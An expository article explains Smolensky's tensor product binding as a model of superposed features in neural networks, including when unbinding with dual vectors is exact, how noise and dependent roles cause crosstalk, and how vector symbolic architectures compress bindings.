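# Role-filler tensor bindings as a model of superposed features in neural networks, and when unbinding fails

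## Features, superposition and the binding problem

Tensor product binding is a method for encoding a structured object, such as a sentence or an ordered list, as one array of numbers. Under certain conditions, a short calculation can then recover every part of the object exactly. Paul Smolensky defined the method in 1990, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, to show how networks of simple units could hold symbolic structures. The method represents a structure as a set of pairs, each consisting of a *role*, which is a position in the structure (such as subject), and a *filler*, which is the item in that position (such as "cats"). *Binding* combines the role and filler into a single object that represents the pair.

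Smolensky proposed a way to design networks. Researchers have since asked whether training alone produces something similar in networks that weren't designed this way, including large language models. They ask this because the usual picture of a network's internal state explains well how it represents the things an input mentions, but does not easily explain how it represents their arrangement.

### Activation vectors and feature directions

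A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and processes them in layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers for every token, called an *activation vector*. The length of that list is the *width*. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven language models, with widths from 1,600 to 5,376. Single entries in the list rarely mean anything a person could name, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are patterns across many entries.

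A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A *feature direction* is the vector added to the activation when the feature is present. McCoy and colleagues give an example with two-dimensional activations, where the direction for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the direction for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that real networks work like this example. In symbols, an activation vector h has the form

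h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where each w is a feature direction and each f is a number giving the strength of that feature, often just 1 for present and 0 for absent. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute. How well the hypothesis holds also depends heavily on what one counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a case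 in which researchers tried to read the board from a network trained on records of the game Othello. Their accuracy was 62 to 75 per cent when they classified discs as black or white, and 99 per cent when they classified them as "mine" or "yours".

### Reading a feature back

The standard tool for such tests is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a weighted sum of each activation's entries, plus a constant, to predict the label. For a single feature, the weights form a vector, and the reading is the dot product of that vector with the activation.

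The obvious weights to try are the feature direction itself, but in the "dogs jump" example they give too high a value for "dogs". The dot product of the sentence vector [2.6, 1.5] with the "dogs" direction is 4.75, whereas "dogs" alone would give 4.09. After rescaling so that "dogs" alone gives 1, the sentence gives 1.16. The extra 0.16 comes entirely from "jump", whose direction is not at right angles to that of "dogs". This unwanted contribution from other stored items is called *crosstalk*, or sometimes interference.

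The weights [0.476, −0.159] remove the interference. Their dot product is 1 with "dogs" and 0 with "jump" (up to rounding), so they read 1 from the sentence and 0 from "jump" on its own. A probe can read its feature cleanly if it is orthogonal to the directions of all the other features, even when the feature directions are not orthogonal to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same point with directions for "cat" and "happy". The paper therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features add up linearly inside the activation and that a linear probe can recover them. The first may hold without the second.

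Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* does not require anyone to name the property in advance. It is a small auxiliary network that turns each activation into a much longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. The learned directions are candidates for the feature directions of the network being studied.

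Neither linear probes nor sparse autoencoders are enough to show how the network itself works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that linear probes can read many properties of the input even from randomly initialised networks, so a probe's success does not show that the network uses the property it reads. They also cite a result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

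### More features than dimensions

The probe could read "dogs" cleanly because there were only two features in two dimensions. If a third direction, for "cats", is added to the same plane, a probe for "dogs" would have to be orthogonal to both other directions. Only the zero vector is, and it can't detect any feature. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions must overlap.

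Interpretability researchers had speculated about superposition for years, and mathematicians had long studied a related problem, compressed sensing, which is the recovery of mostly-zero vectors from few measurements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first direct demonstration they knew of in a neural network. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, when each feature was absent four times in five, it represented four features in two pairs, with the vectors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all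 five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through a still smaller case that shows why rarity helps. Two features are stored in a single number, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. A reader that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, this happens once in 400 inputs. The best linear reader does far worse, accounting for half of each feature's variance however rare the features become. A poor score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the information is absent, or only that extracting it takes a nonlinear step.

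Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with a vector's width, so wide vectors can hold many features with little overlap between any two. They call it "very unclear" what carries over from toy models to real networks. One popular sign of superposition, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Such neurons would appear even if a network merely rotated a set of perfectly orthogonal directions away from the neuron axes.

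### The binding problem

Crosstalk arises when a network has too few dimensions to give every feature an orthogonal direction. A network with unlimited width could avoid it, but a second difficulty would remain.

If "cats chase dogs" is encoded as the sum of the directions for its three words, "dogs chase cats" gets the same vector, because addition ignores order. No probe, linear or otherwise, can tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues list other pairs with the same problem, such as 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that plans to deceive its user and a user who plans to deceive the model.

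This is the *binding problem*, a simple form of which Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961 in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. In their example, a network with separate features for colour and shape is shown a red apple and a green pear. It activates red, green, apple and pear, the same features it would activate for a green apple and a red pear. Neuroscientists named this the "superposition catastrophe" in the 1980s. "Superposition" has a different sense there than in the 2022 toy models. The catastrophe comes from adding up the representations of several objects, and it occurs even when all the directions are orthogonal.

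Trained networks can keep track of order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of small networks that learn to reverse a list, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. When such a network passes the whole list through one vector, that vector has to encode both the numbers and their positions.

### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to keep the plain sum but change the features. The network learns one direction for "cats as subject" and another, unrelated one for "cats as object", instead of a single direction for "cats". The sum for "cats chase dogs" then differs from the sum for "dogs chase cats", and the linear representation hypothesis still holds unchanged.

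The alternative is to learn one vector per word and one per position, and combine them with a fixed rule. The rule must involve multiplication, because addition alone would lose the word order. If "cats as subject" were just the "cats" vector plus the "subject" vector, the whole sentence would be the sum of three word vectors and three position vectors, and swapping cats and dogs would again change nothing. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a version in which each position has its own matrix. The network multiplies each word's vector by the matrix for its position and adds the results. With matrices A and B, the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, which generally differs from Ay + Bx. Smolensky's tensor product instead gives each position a vector, and multiplies every entry of the word vector by every entry of the position vector.

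Of the two repairs, the systematic scheme requires a network to learn far fewer vectors. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues used lists drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible positions. Separate directions for every noun in every position would require 300 × 12 = 3,600 vectors. The systematic scheme needs 300 + 12 = 312, plus one shared map that turns each combined pair into a vector of the network's width. Adding a noun requires 12 more vectors with separate directions, but only one with the systematic scheme.

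The numbers in the shared map also count, so its size determines whether the scheme needs fewer numbers than separate directions would. Suppose the width is 1,600. The 3,600 separate directions then contain 5.76 million numbers. If word vectors have 20 entries and position vectors have 5, each pair yields 100 products, so the map contains 160,000 numbers, and the word and position vectors add about 6,000 more. But if every noun and every position has its own dimension (300 entries and 12), there are 3,600 products, and the map also contains 5.76 million numbers because it is again a list of separate directions. The shared map therefore reduces the total only if words share dimensions with one another or positions do.

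A list of separate directions, one for each word in each grammatical position, is plausible for 300 nouns because it needs only 3,600 vectors and a wide activation has room for a great many nearly orthogonal directions. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words in 100 positions would need five million directions, and Zhang and McCoy judge the count for natural language "hopelessly large". Separate directions also share nothing, so a network trained on "linguist" only as an object would have no vector ready for "linguist" as a subject, while a systematic rule would supply one immediately. McCoy and colleagues tested this difference by withholding chosen pairs when they fitted their approximations to trained networks.

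Inspecting a sparse autoencoder's output would be a poor substitute for such a test. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that stores x + Ay, where x and y draw on the same m features. An autoencoder trained on those sums would probably learn 2m directions, one for each feature and one for its "echo", the feature transformed by A. A researcher would see separate directions for the same concept in different positions, although the single matrix A generates half of them from the other half.

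### Composition and superposition

Both repairs spread a structure over many numbers, and people have long called such codes "distributed representations". In an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023), Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that the phrase covers two separate ideas. *Composition* means describing a thing by independent features that combine, such as colour and shape. *Superposition* means packing more items into a set of neurons than there are neurons.

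Olah compares ways of coding coloured shapes, using an example from Thorpe's 1989 discussion of neural coding. In a local code, each combination has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for blue squares. A compositional code has a neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs fewer neurons and represents red the same way whatever the shape. A dense code numbers the combinations in binary, so four neurons can represent sixteen combinations, but a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

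A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns, which limits both how many features it can represent and how freely they can combine. Representing every combination of n features takes 2ⁿ patterns, so at most m freely combining features fit. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and 2ᵐ of them fit. Intermediate cases are possible when only a few features are present at a time, because the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other uses.

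The local code can represent a red circle next to a blue square without confusion because each has its own neuron, as "cats as subject" does. The compositional code suffers from the superposition catastrophe. A role-filler scheme is meant to be compositional without that failure, by reusing one vector for "cats" in every position while keeping the positions distinct. It usually needs superposition too. In a network of width 1,600, the 312 word and position vectors generate 3,600 pair directions, which cannot all be orthogonal. Wattenberg and Viégas remark that their matrix version, in effect, uses superposition to create composition.

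It is an empirical question whether the overlapping feature directions in trained networks can be factored into roles and fillers and, if so, whether each filler can still be recovered exactly despite the overlap.

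## Tensor product binding and when unbinding is exact

Tensor product binding starts from a list of filler vectors, each with d_f entries, and a list of role vectors, each with d_r entries. The products of filler f's entries with role r's entries form a grid with d_f rows and d_r columns. This grid, the *outer product* f rᵀ, is the binding of f to r. A structure is the sum of its bindings:

M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

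M is the structure's *tensor product representation*. It has d_f × d_r entries however many bindings it contains.

For example, we can represent "cats chase dogs", ignoring the verb, with filler vectors (1, 2, 0) for cats and (2, 0, 1) for dogs, and role vectors r₁ = (1, 0) for subject and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for object. Binding cats to subject gives a matrix with rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Binding dogs to object gives a matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum M has rows (2.2, 1.6), (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For "dogs chase cats", the sum has rows (2.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) and (1, 0), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation.

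Smolensky showed in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that many older network designs are special cases of this scheme. If every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, M keeps each filler in its own column. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had this layout, with a separate pool of units for each of seven letter positions. When role vectors have several non-zero entries, as r₂ does, the bindings share columns and unbinding has to separate them.

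### Dual vectors

Multiplying M by a vector u with d_r entries gives

Mu = f₁(r₁·u) + f₂(r₂·u) + … + fₙ(rₙ·u)

Multiplying the summed filler-role outer products by a vector u on the role side gives a sum of the fillers, each weighted by the dot product of its role with u. Unbinding a role exactly requires a u that gives that role's filler a weight of 1 and every other filler 0.

The obvious vector to unbind with is the role vector itself. In the example, multiplying M by r₁ gives the first column of M, (2.2, 2, 0.6), which is cats + 0.6 dogs. The coefficient 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between the two roles, so unbinding this way avoids crosstalk only if the roles are orthogonal.

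The *dual vector* for subject is u₁ = (1, −0.75). Its dot product with r₁ is 1, and with r₂ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Multiplying M by u₁ gives (2.2 − 1.2, 2, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 2, 0), which is exactly cats. The dual vector for object is (0, 1.25), and multiplying M by it gives exactly dogs. This is the same correction that let a probe read "dogs" cleanly from "dogs jump", applied here to roles.

Every role has a dual if the roles are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Any role rⱼ can be split into a weighted sum of the other roles and a part p that is orthogonal to all of them. Because the roles are independent, p is not zero. The dual uⱼ is p divided by its squared length. Its dot product with every other role is 0, because p is orthogonal to them, and its dot product with rⱼ is p·p / |p|² = 1. With u = uⱼ, every term in the formula for Mu except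 fⱼ therefore vanishes. In the example, p = r₁ − 0.6r₂ = (0.64, −0.48) and its squared length is 0.64, so the dual of r₁ is (1, −0.75).

If the roles are orthogonal and have length 1, each role is its own dual, so p is rⱼ. Orthogonality is sufficient for exact unbinding but not necessary. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) assumes orthogonal unit vectors throughout, but only for convenience. It notes that the results would hold for any independent vectors, with the duals taken from the rows of an inverse matrix.

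### More roles than dimensions

If a third role, r₃ = (0, 1), holds the verb, the dual (1, −0.75) returns f₁ − 0.75f₃ instead of f₁, because its dot product with r₃ is −0.75. No other choice of u removes the error, just as no probe could read "dogs" without error from two dimensions that also held "jump" and "cats".

A cleverer way of reading M would not help either. Because r₂ = 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₃, the sum of the three bindings simplifies to

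M = (f₁ + 0.6f₂)r₁ᵀ + (f₃ + 0.8f₂)r₃ᵀ

M contains only two combinations of the three fillers. Adding any vector g to f₂ while subtracting 0.6g from f₁ and 0.8g from f₃ leaves M unchanged, so no procedure can recover the fillers if they can be any vectors. The same argument applies to every linearly dependent set of roles.

Linear dependence among role vectors prevents exact unbinding only for the roles that take part in it. For example, if three roles lie in a plane and a fourth points out of that plane, the fourth still has a dual, which is a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with the others. Its filler can therefore be recovered exactly.

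Whether unbinding is exact also depends on which roles are filled at the same time, because Smolensky's theorem requires independence only among the roles that a given structure fills. When the verb role is empty, reading the subject with (1, −0.75) is exact again. When the object role is empty instead, the right vector is (1, 0). A procedure that is given the filled roles can pick the right vector each time, but a fixed linear probe uses the same weights for every structure, so they must be orthogonal to every role that ever appears alongside the one it reads.

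### Noise

If each entry of M has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, reading with u gives each entry of the recovered filler an error with standard deviation σ times the length of u. The dual (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so reading with it gives errors with a standard deviation 25 per cent larger than reading with r₁ would.

The dual's length is 1/|p|, which grows without limit as the role approaches a weighted sum of the others. For two roles of length 1 whose cosine is c, the length is 1/√(1 − c²), or about 7 when c = 0.99. The roles are then still independent and unbinding is exact in principle, but it can magnify errors in M by that factor.

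Zhang and McCoy had this problem with approximate role vectors that they had fitted by gradient descent, and used a standard remedy, Tikhonov regularisation. If R is the matrix whose columns are the roles, the exact duals are the columns of R(RᵀR)⁻¹. The regularised version adds a small number λ to the diagonal of RᵀR before inverting it. This keeps the duals short but reintroduces some crosstalk. The table shows the effect for two roles of length 1 and λ = 0.1, the value Zhang and McCoy chose.

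| Cosine between roles | Length of exact dual | Regularised reading returns | Length of regularised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 f₁ | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.87 f₁ + 0.07 f₂ | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.52 f₁ + 0.43 f₂ | 0.80 |

At a cosine of 0.6 the remedy costs little. At 0.99 it cures the noise by mixing the two fillers almost equally.

### More fillers than dimensions

The proof of exact unbinding puts no condition on the fillers. They can be linearly dependent, close together, and far more numerous than the dimensions of their space, and the dual vector of a role still recovers the right filler. This asymmetry between roles and fillers is the theorem's most useful consequence, because a language has many words and comparatively few grammatical positions.

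With McCoy and colleagues' 300 nouns and 12 positions, the position vectors need at least 12 entries for a list that fills every position to be unbound exactly. Vectors with 5 entries would make the shared map smaller, but 12 vectors in 5 dimensions are always dependent. Vectors with 12 entries can be independent. If the noun vectors have 20 entries, M then has 240, and the map to a width of 1,600 contains 384,000 numbers, a fifteenth of the 5.76 million in a list of separate directions. Most of the saving therefore comes from letting the nouns share dimensions, which still allows exact unbinding.

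Unbinding returns a vector, and *cleanup* then matches it to the nearest entry in a list of known fillers. Without noise, cleanup only requires every filler to have a different vector. With noise, it is certain to succeed if the error in the recovered vector is shorter than half the distance from the true filler to its nearest neighbour. Placing the fillers closer together makes unbinding less tolerant of noise, but it does not create crosstalk between positions.

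The formula for M treats roles and fillers alike, so the asymmetry comes from whether one looks up a filler or a role. Finding the role that "cats" fills requires multiplying M from the other side by a dual of the "cats" vector, which exists only if that vector is linearly independent of the other fillers present. A filler can also occupy several roles at once. For "dogs chase dogs", looking up the role of "dogs" returns the sum of the subject and object vectors.

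### Two fillers in one role

Exact unbinding also requires each role to have only one filler. If cats and dogs are both subjects, their bindings add up to (cats + dogs)r₁ᵀ, and the dual gives cats + dogs. Cleanup might then return either word, or an unrelated word whose vector lies near the sum.

The loss is worse when M holds two structures. Smolensky's 1990 paper gives the example of two-letter strings. Adding the representations of "ab" and "cd" puts a and c in first position and b and d in second. Adding "ad" and "cb" gives the same total, so M doesn't record which letters belonged together, even when the roles are orthogonal.

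One repair is to define roles by context, so that a fills the role "followed by b" and c fills "followed by d", which makes the two totals differ. However, context roles create other ambiguities. If a role consists of the neighbours on both sides, "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of bindings. Context roles also restrict the choice of filler vectors. A natural vector for "followed by b" is the vector for b itself, but letter vectors used as roles must be linearly independent, so 26 letters need at least 26 dimensions.

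A linear step can extract the letter in each position of a single string exactly, but checking whether the two letters match takes a nonlinear step. The representations of "aa" and "bb" have the same sum as those of "ab" and "ba", so any linear readout gives the two pairs the same total score and can't score "aa" and "bb" high and "ab" and "ba" low.

### From the tensor to an activation vector

In accounts of trained networks, a shared linear map takes M to an activation vector. Let vec(M) be the columns of M stacked into one list. Then

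h = W vec(M) + b

where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix and b is a constant offset. To unbind from h, one subtracts b, undoes W, and multiplies the resulting grid by the dual.

If M can be any grid, W can be undone only when it has at least as many rows as columns, so d_f × d_r must not exceed the width. W can lose information even when the roles are independent. For example, if the fillers are single numbers and the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then M is the pair (f₁, f₂). If W adds the two entries, h contains only f₁ + f₂, which stays the same if the two fillers swap roles.

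Often M can't take every possible value, and then W only needs to keep apart the grids that occur. If the fillers span k_f dimensions and the roles span k_r, every possible M lies in a space of k_f × k_r dimensions. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the filler and role vectors had 64 entries each, so M had 4,096, while the network's width was only 256. They found that a regularised inverse of W often recovered M anyway. They offered no principled explanation, but suggested that the tensors might not fill their whole space. The size of their data supports this, because the lists contained 20 different tokens in 6 positions. The tensors therefore span at most 20 × 6 = 120 dimensions, and a width of 256 is large enough to keep them all distinct.

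Even if the activation space is large enough to hold the tensor, W may shrink some directions almost to zero. Inverting W then magnifies any error in those directions, just as a long dual does. Zhang and McCoy found this when they fitted filler and role vectors with 20 entries each to a network of width 400, which made W square. Inverting W recovered the tensor from the output of their fitted approximation but not from the network's real activations, although the two were closely correlated. Many of W's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, were close to zero. They had to choose the strength of the regularisation carefully, by trying values on 128 activations whose fillers and roles they already knew.

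With W included, the tensor product is closely related to the version of binding in which each position has its own matrix. Applying W to a binding f rᵀ has the same effect as multiplying f by a matrix built from blocks of W, weighted by the entries of r. The activation is then

h = A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + … + Aₙfₙ + b

with one matrix per role. If the roles are independent, a suitable W can produce any set of matrices, so the two schemes are equivalent. Dependent roles do restrict the matrices. If r₂ = 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₃, then A₂ must equal 0.6A₁ + 0.8A₃.

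### Role angles that a fit cannot determine

Suppose a researcher fits fillers, roles and W to a network's activations and finds that the subject and object roles have a cosine of 0.6. This fit doesn't support the conclusion that the network represents subjects and objects as somewhat similar.

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which are the two duals from the example. It leaves r₁ = (1, 0) unchanged and maps r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Replacing every role r by Ar changes M into MAᵀ. A new W that first undoes this change produces the same h for every input, so the new fit has orthogonal roles and exactly the same error as the old one. Any invertible change to the filler vectors can be undone in the same way, so their angles are not determined either. Smolensky used a similar fact to relate codes that give each role its own column to codes in which roles share columns.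 A linear map converts one into the other, and networks built on the two behave alike if all their units are linear.

Whether the fitted role vectors are linearly independent does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates preserves every linear relation among them. If r₂ = 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₃ holds before the change, it holds afterwards. Finding independence may mean little, though, because Zhang and McCoy always gave their role vectors more dimensions than there were roles, and vectors fitted under those conditions are almost certain to be independent. Whether unbinding works on the network then depends on how well W keeps the bindings separate.

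This also changes how to measure noise. The sevenfold amplification at a cosine of 0.99 applies to errors in M, but in a real network the errors are in h. Their amplification depends on the length of the combined weights that read a filler directly from h, and changing the role coordinates does not change those weights.

### Structures inside structures

A filler can itself be a structure. In "owls know that cats chase dogs", the object of "know" is a clause with its own grid M. Binding M to the outer object role multiplies each entry of M by each entry of the role vector, which gives a three-way array with d_f × d_r × d_r entries. Unbinding with the dual of the outer role recovers M, and unbinding M with the dual of an inner role then recovers the word in that role. Both steps are exact if the roles are linearly independent.

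Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation by d_r. With 20-entry fillers and three roles, one level takes 60 numbers, two take 180, three take 540 and four take 1,620. Four levels would exceed the width of the narrowest language model that McCoy and colleagues analysed. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by compressing every binding to a fixed width, which generally makes unbinding inexact.

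For trees, Smolensky used one role for each path from the root, such as "left branch of the right branch". A single linear map can then extract the whole left subtree. It removes the first step from every path that begins with "left" and sends all other roles to zero.

Smolensky and colleagues used four-way arrays to answer questions about short stories. They encoded a fact such as "the apple is at John at time 1" as the tensor product of the vectors for "at", the apple, John and time 1, then summed these products over all the facts. Multiplying the sum by the vectors for "at", the apple and time 1 returns the vector for John. The words in the question act as roles, so their vectors have to be independent. If two stored facts match the question, the result is the sum of the two answers, as with any doubly filled role. With d entries per vector, the array has d⁴ entries, or 160,000 for d =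 20.

### Unbinding with dependent roles

Exact unbinding becomes impractical when there are very many possible positions and each structure fills only a few. *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme* (Haley and Smolensky, 2020) calculates the size required for the grammatical trees of English sentences. Among the trees of up to about 150 nodes in its collection, the greatest depth was 29 and the most children any node had was 98. Giving every possible position in a tree of that depth and width an independent role would take about 5.7 × 10⁵⁵ dimensions. With 150-entry fillers, the tensor would need 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ numbers, although no tree would fill more than about 150 positions.

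They instead used role vectors with far fewer dimensions, accepting that these would be dependent. A cryptographic hash function turned the path to each node into a random-looking unit vector, so they did not have to store any roles. To unbind a position, they multiplied by the role vector itself and then applied cleanup, choosing the known filler with the highest cosine similarity to the result.

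If fillers must come from a known list, M may still identify the structure even though no linear reading can recover the fillers exactly. The earlier impossibility argument allowed fillers to be any vectors, but shifting three fillers from the list by multiples of g will usually produce vectors that are not on it.

In tests with random roles and random fillers, the error rate was generally below 1 per cent when there were fewer than about two bindings per role dimension. At that limit, the result of unbinding includes crosstalk from about 2n other fillers, each with a typical weight of 1/√n, where n is the role dimension. The crosstalk has a total length of about √2, which is more than the length of the correct filler. But the fillers in these tests had 100 dimensions, and the crosstalk points in a random direction among them. Its dot product with a wrong candidate filler is typically only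 about 0.14, while the correct filler contributes 1 to its own score. Even lists of 50,000 candidates made little difference to the error rate.

Haley and Smolensky found a similar limit for English sentences of up to 50 words, using role vectors with only 25 entries. For trees, the limit was lower, between 0.69 and 1 binding per role dimension. Role vectors with 200 entries and filler vectors with 150, which make a tensor of 30,000 numbers, were enough to reconstruct trees of fewer than 150 nodes with an error below 1 per cent. The decoder also had to determine where each branch ended, and one mistake could add or remove an entire subtree. In a preliminary test where the decoder was given the branch endings, the limit rose back to about two bindings per role dimension.

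Crosstalk does the most damage when it doesn't cancel. Haley and Smolensky considered a structure in which one role holds one filler and k other roles all hold a second filler, so that every intrusion lies along the same line. For large k, they bounded the probability of returning the wrong one of the two by

e^(−n/2k) / √(2πn/k)

The bound is 24 per cent when there are as many intruders as role dimensions, and it falls below 0.1 per cent when there are ten role dimensions per intruder. Exact unbinding has no such worst case, because a dual gives the other fillers zero weight whether or not they are alike.

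## Compressing bindings into a vector of fixed width

Dependent roles make the tensor smaller, but it still grows with every level of nesting. If fillers and roles each have d entries, a single binding has d² entries and one nested a level deeper has d³. A *vector symbolic architecture* avoids this growth by giving every result d entries. A word, a role-filler pair and a whole sentence then have the same width, so any of them can be a filler in a larger structure.

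Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses "vector symbolic architectures" to name a family of schemes descended from Smolensky's tensor product. Each reduces the d² entries of the outer product to d numbers. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, compare eleven of these schemes. Most bind each filler to its role, sum the bindings, unbind with a role, and clean up the result. Cleanup is usually essential because unbinding seldom returns the exact filler. The definition in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) requires only that unbinding give a vector correlated with the right filler.

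### Elementwise multiplication

Gayler (1998), in *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy*, proposed a particularly simple way to bind. In its most common form, every role and filler is a random vector of 1s and −1s, and binding multiplies them entry by entry, written r\*f. Since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1, r\*r is a vector of 1s, and multiplying by r a second time undoes the binding:

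r\*(r\*f) = f

A single pair therefore unbinds exactly. For a sum of two pairs, multiplying by the first role gives

r₁\*(r₁\*f_a + r₂\*f_b) = f_a + r₁\*r₂\*f_b

The first term is the right filler and the second is noise. The table shows the calculation for "cats chase dogs", again without the verb, in eight dimensions.

| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| cats | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| dogs | (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) |
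| owls | (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| subject | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| object | (1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1) |
| subject\*cats | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1) |
| object\*dogs | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| sum of the two bindings | (2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) |
| subject\*sum | (2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 2, 0) |

The last row is the result of unbinding the subject. It doesn't exactly match any word in the table, but its dot product is 8 with cats and 0 with dogs and owls, so cleanup returns cats. Multiplying the sum by the object vector instead gives scores of 0, 8 and 0, so cleanup returns dogs.

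Subtracting cats from the last row leaves the noise, (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1), which is as long as cats. In general, reading one role from a sum of k pairs gives the filler plus k − 1 noise vectors, each as long as the filler. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) points out that orthogonal roles remove this noise entirely when the binding is a tensor product. The subject and object vectors in the table are also orthogonal, but the noise remains because the binding is elementwise multiplication.

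### Cleanup

As with Haley and Smolensky's dependent roles, the noise is tolerable because it points in an unrelated direction. With random vectors of 1,000 entries and two pairs in the sum, the right word scores 1,000, give or take about 32, while a wrong word typically scores within about 45 of zero. Cleanup only has to pick the known item with the highest score.

This also explains how a vector of d numbers can store several fillers of d numbers each. It stores them "with very poor fidelity" (Plate, 1995, *Holographic Reduced Representations*). Identifying three pairs of items from a list of 1,024 takes at most 60 bits, and Plate estimates that a vector of 512 real numbers can comfortably hold that much. The list supplies the rest of the detail, so it has to contain every item the system might need to return.

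### Circular convolution

Plate's own scheme binds by *circular convolution*, which adds up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. For a role c = (c₀, c₁, c₂) and a filler x = (x₀, x₁, x₂), the binding t has the entries

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

Each of the nine products appears once. To unbind, one reverses the order of the role's entries after the first, which gives (c₀, c₂, c₁), and convolves this vector with t. The first entry of the result is

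(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²)x₀ + (c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₂c₀)(x₁ + x₂)

and the other two follow the same pattern. The filler comes back exactly if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. The role (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both conditions. It binds (3, 0, 6) into (6, 0, 3), and unbinding returns (3, 0, 6). The role (0.8, 0.6, 0) also has length 1, but its second bracket is 0.48, and unbinding returns (5.88, 4.32, 7.44).

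Plate draws the entries of each vector at random with variance 1/d. The first bracket is then close to 1, and each unwanted product is small, but there are so many that together they form a noise vector about as long as the filler. Unbinding even a single pair therefore returns a vector whose cosine with the original filler is only about 0.7.

That is often enough for cleanup. In a simulation with 512-entry vectors, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as a label for eating plus two bindings. Unbinding the agent gave scores of 0.62 for Mark, 0.47 for John and 0.41 for Paul. John and Paul scored well because their vectors shared components for "being" and "person" with Mark's. Unbinding the object of "John ate", which has none, gave a best score of 0.07, so a low score can reveal an empty role.

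An exact inverse under convolution usually exists too, but for most vectors it unbinds less accurately than the approximate inverse. The Fourier transform turns convolution into elementwise multiplication of complex numbers. The approximate inverse reverses the angle of each number and keeps its magnitude, while the exact inverse reverses the angle and takes the reciprocal of the magnitude. The reciprocal of a magnitude close to zero is very large, so it amplifies any noise, just as a long dual vector does.

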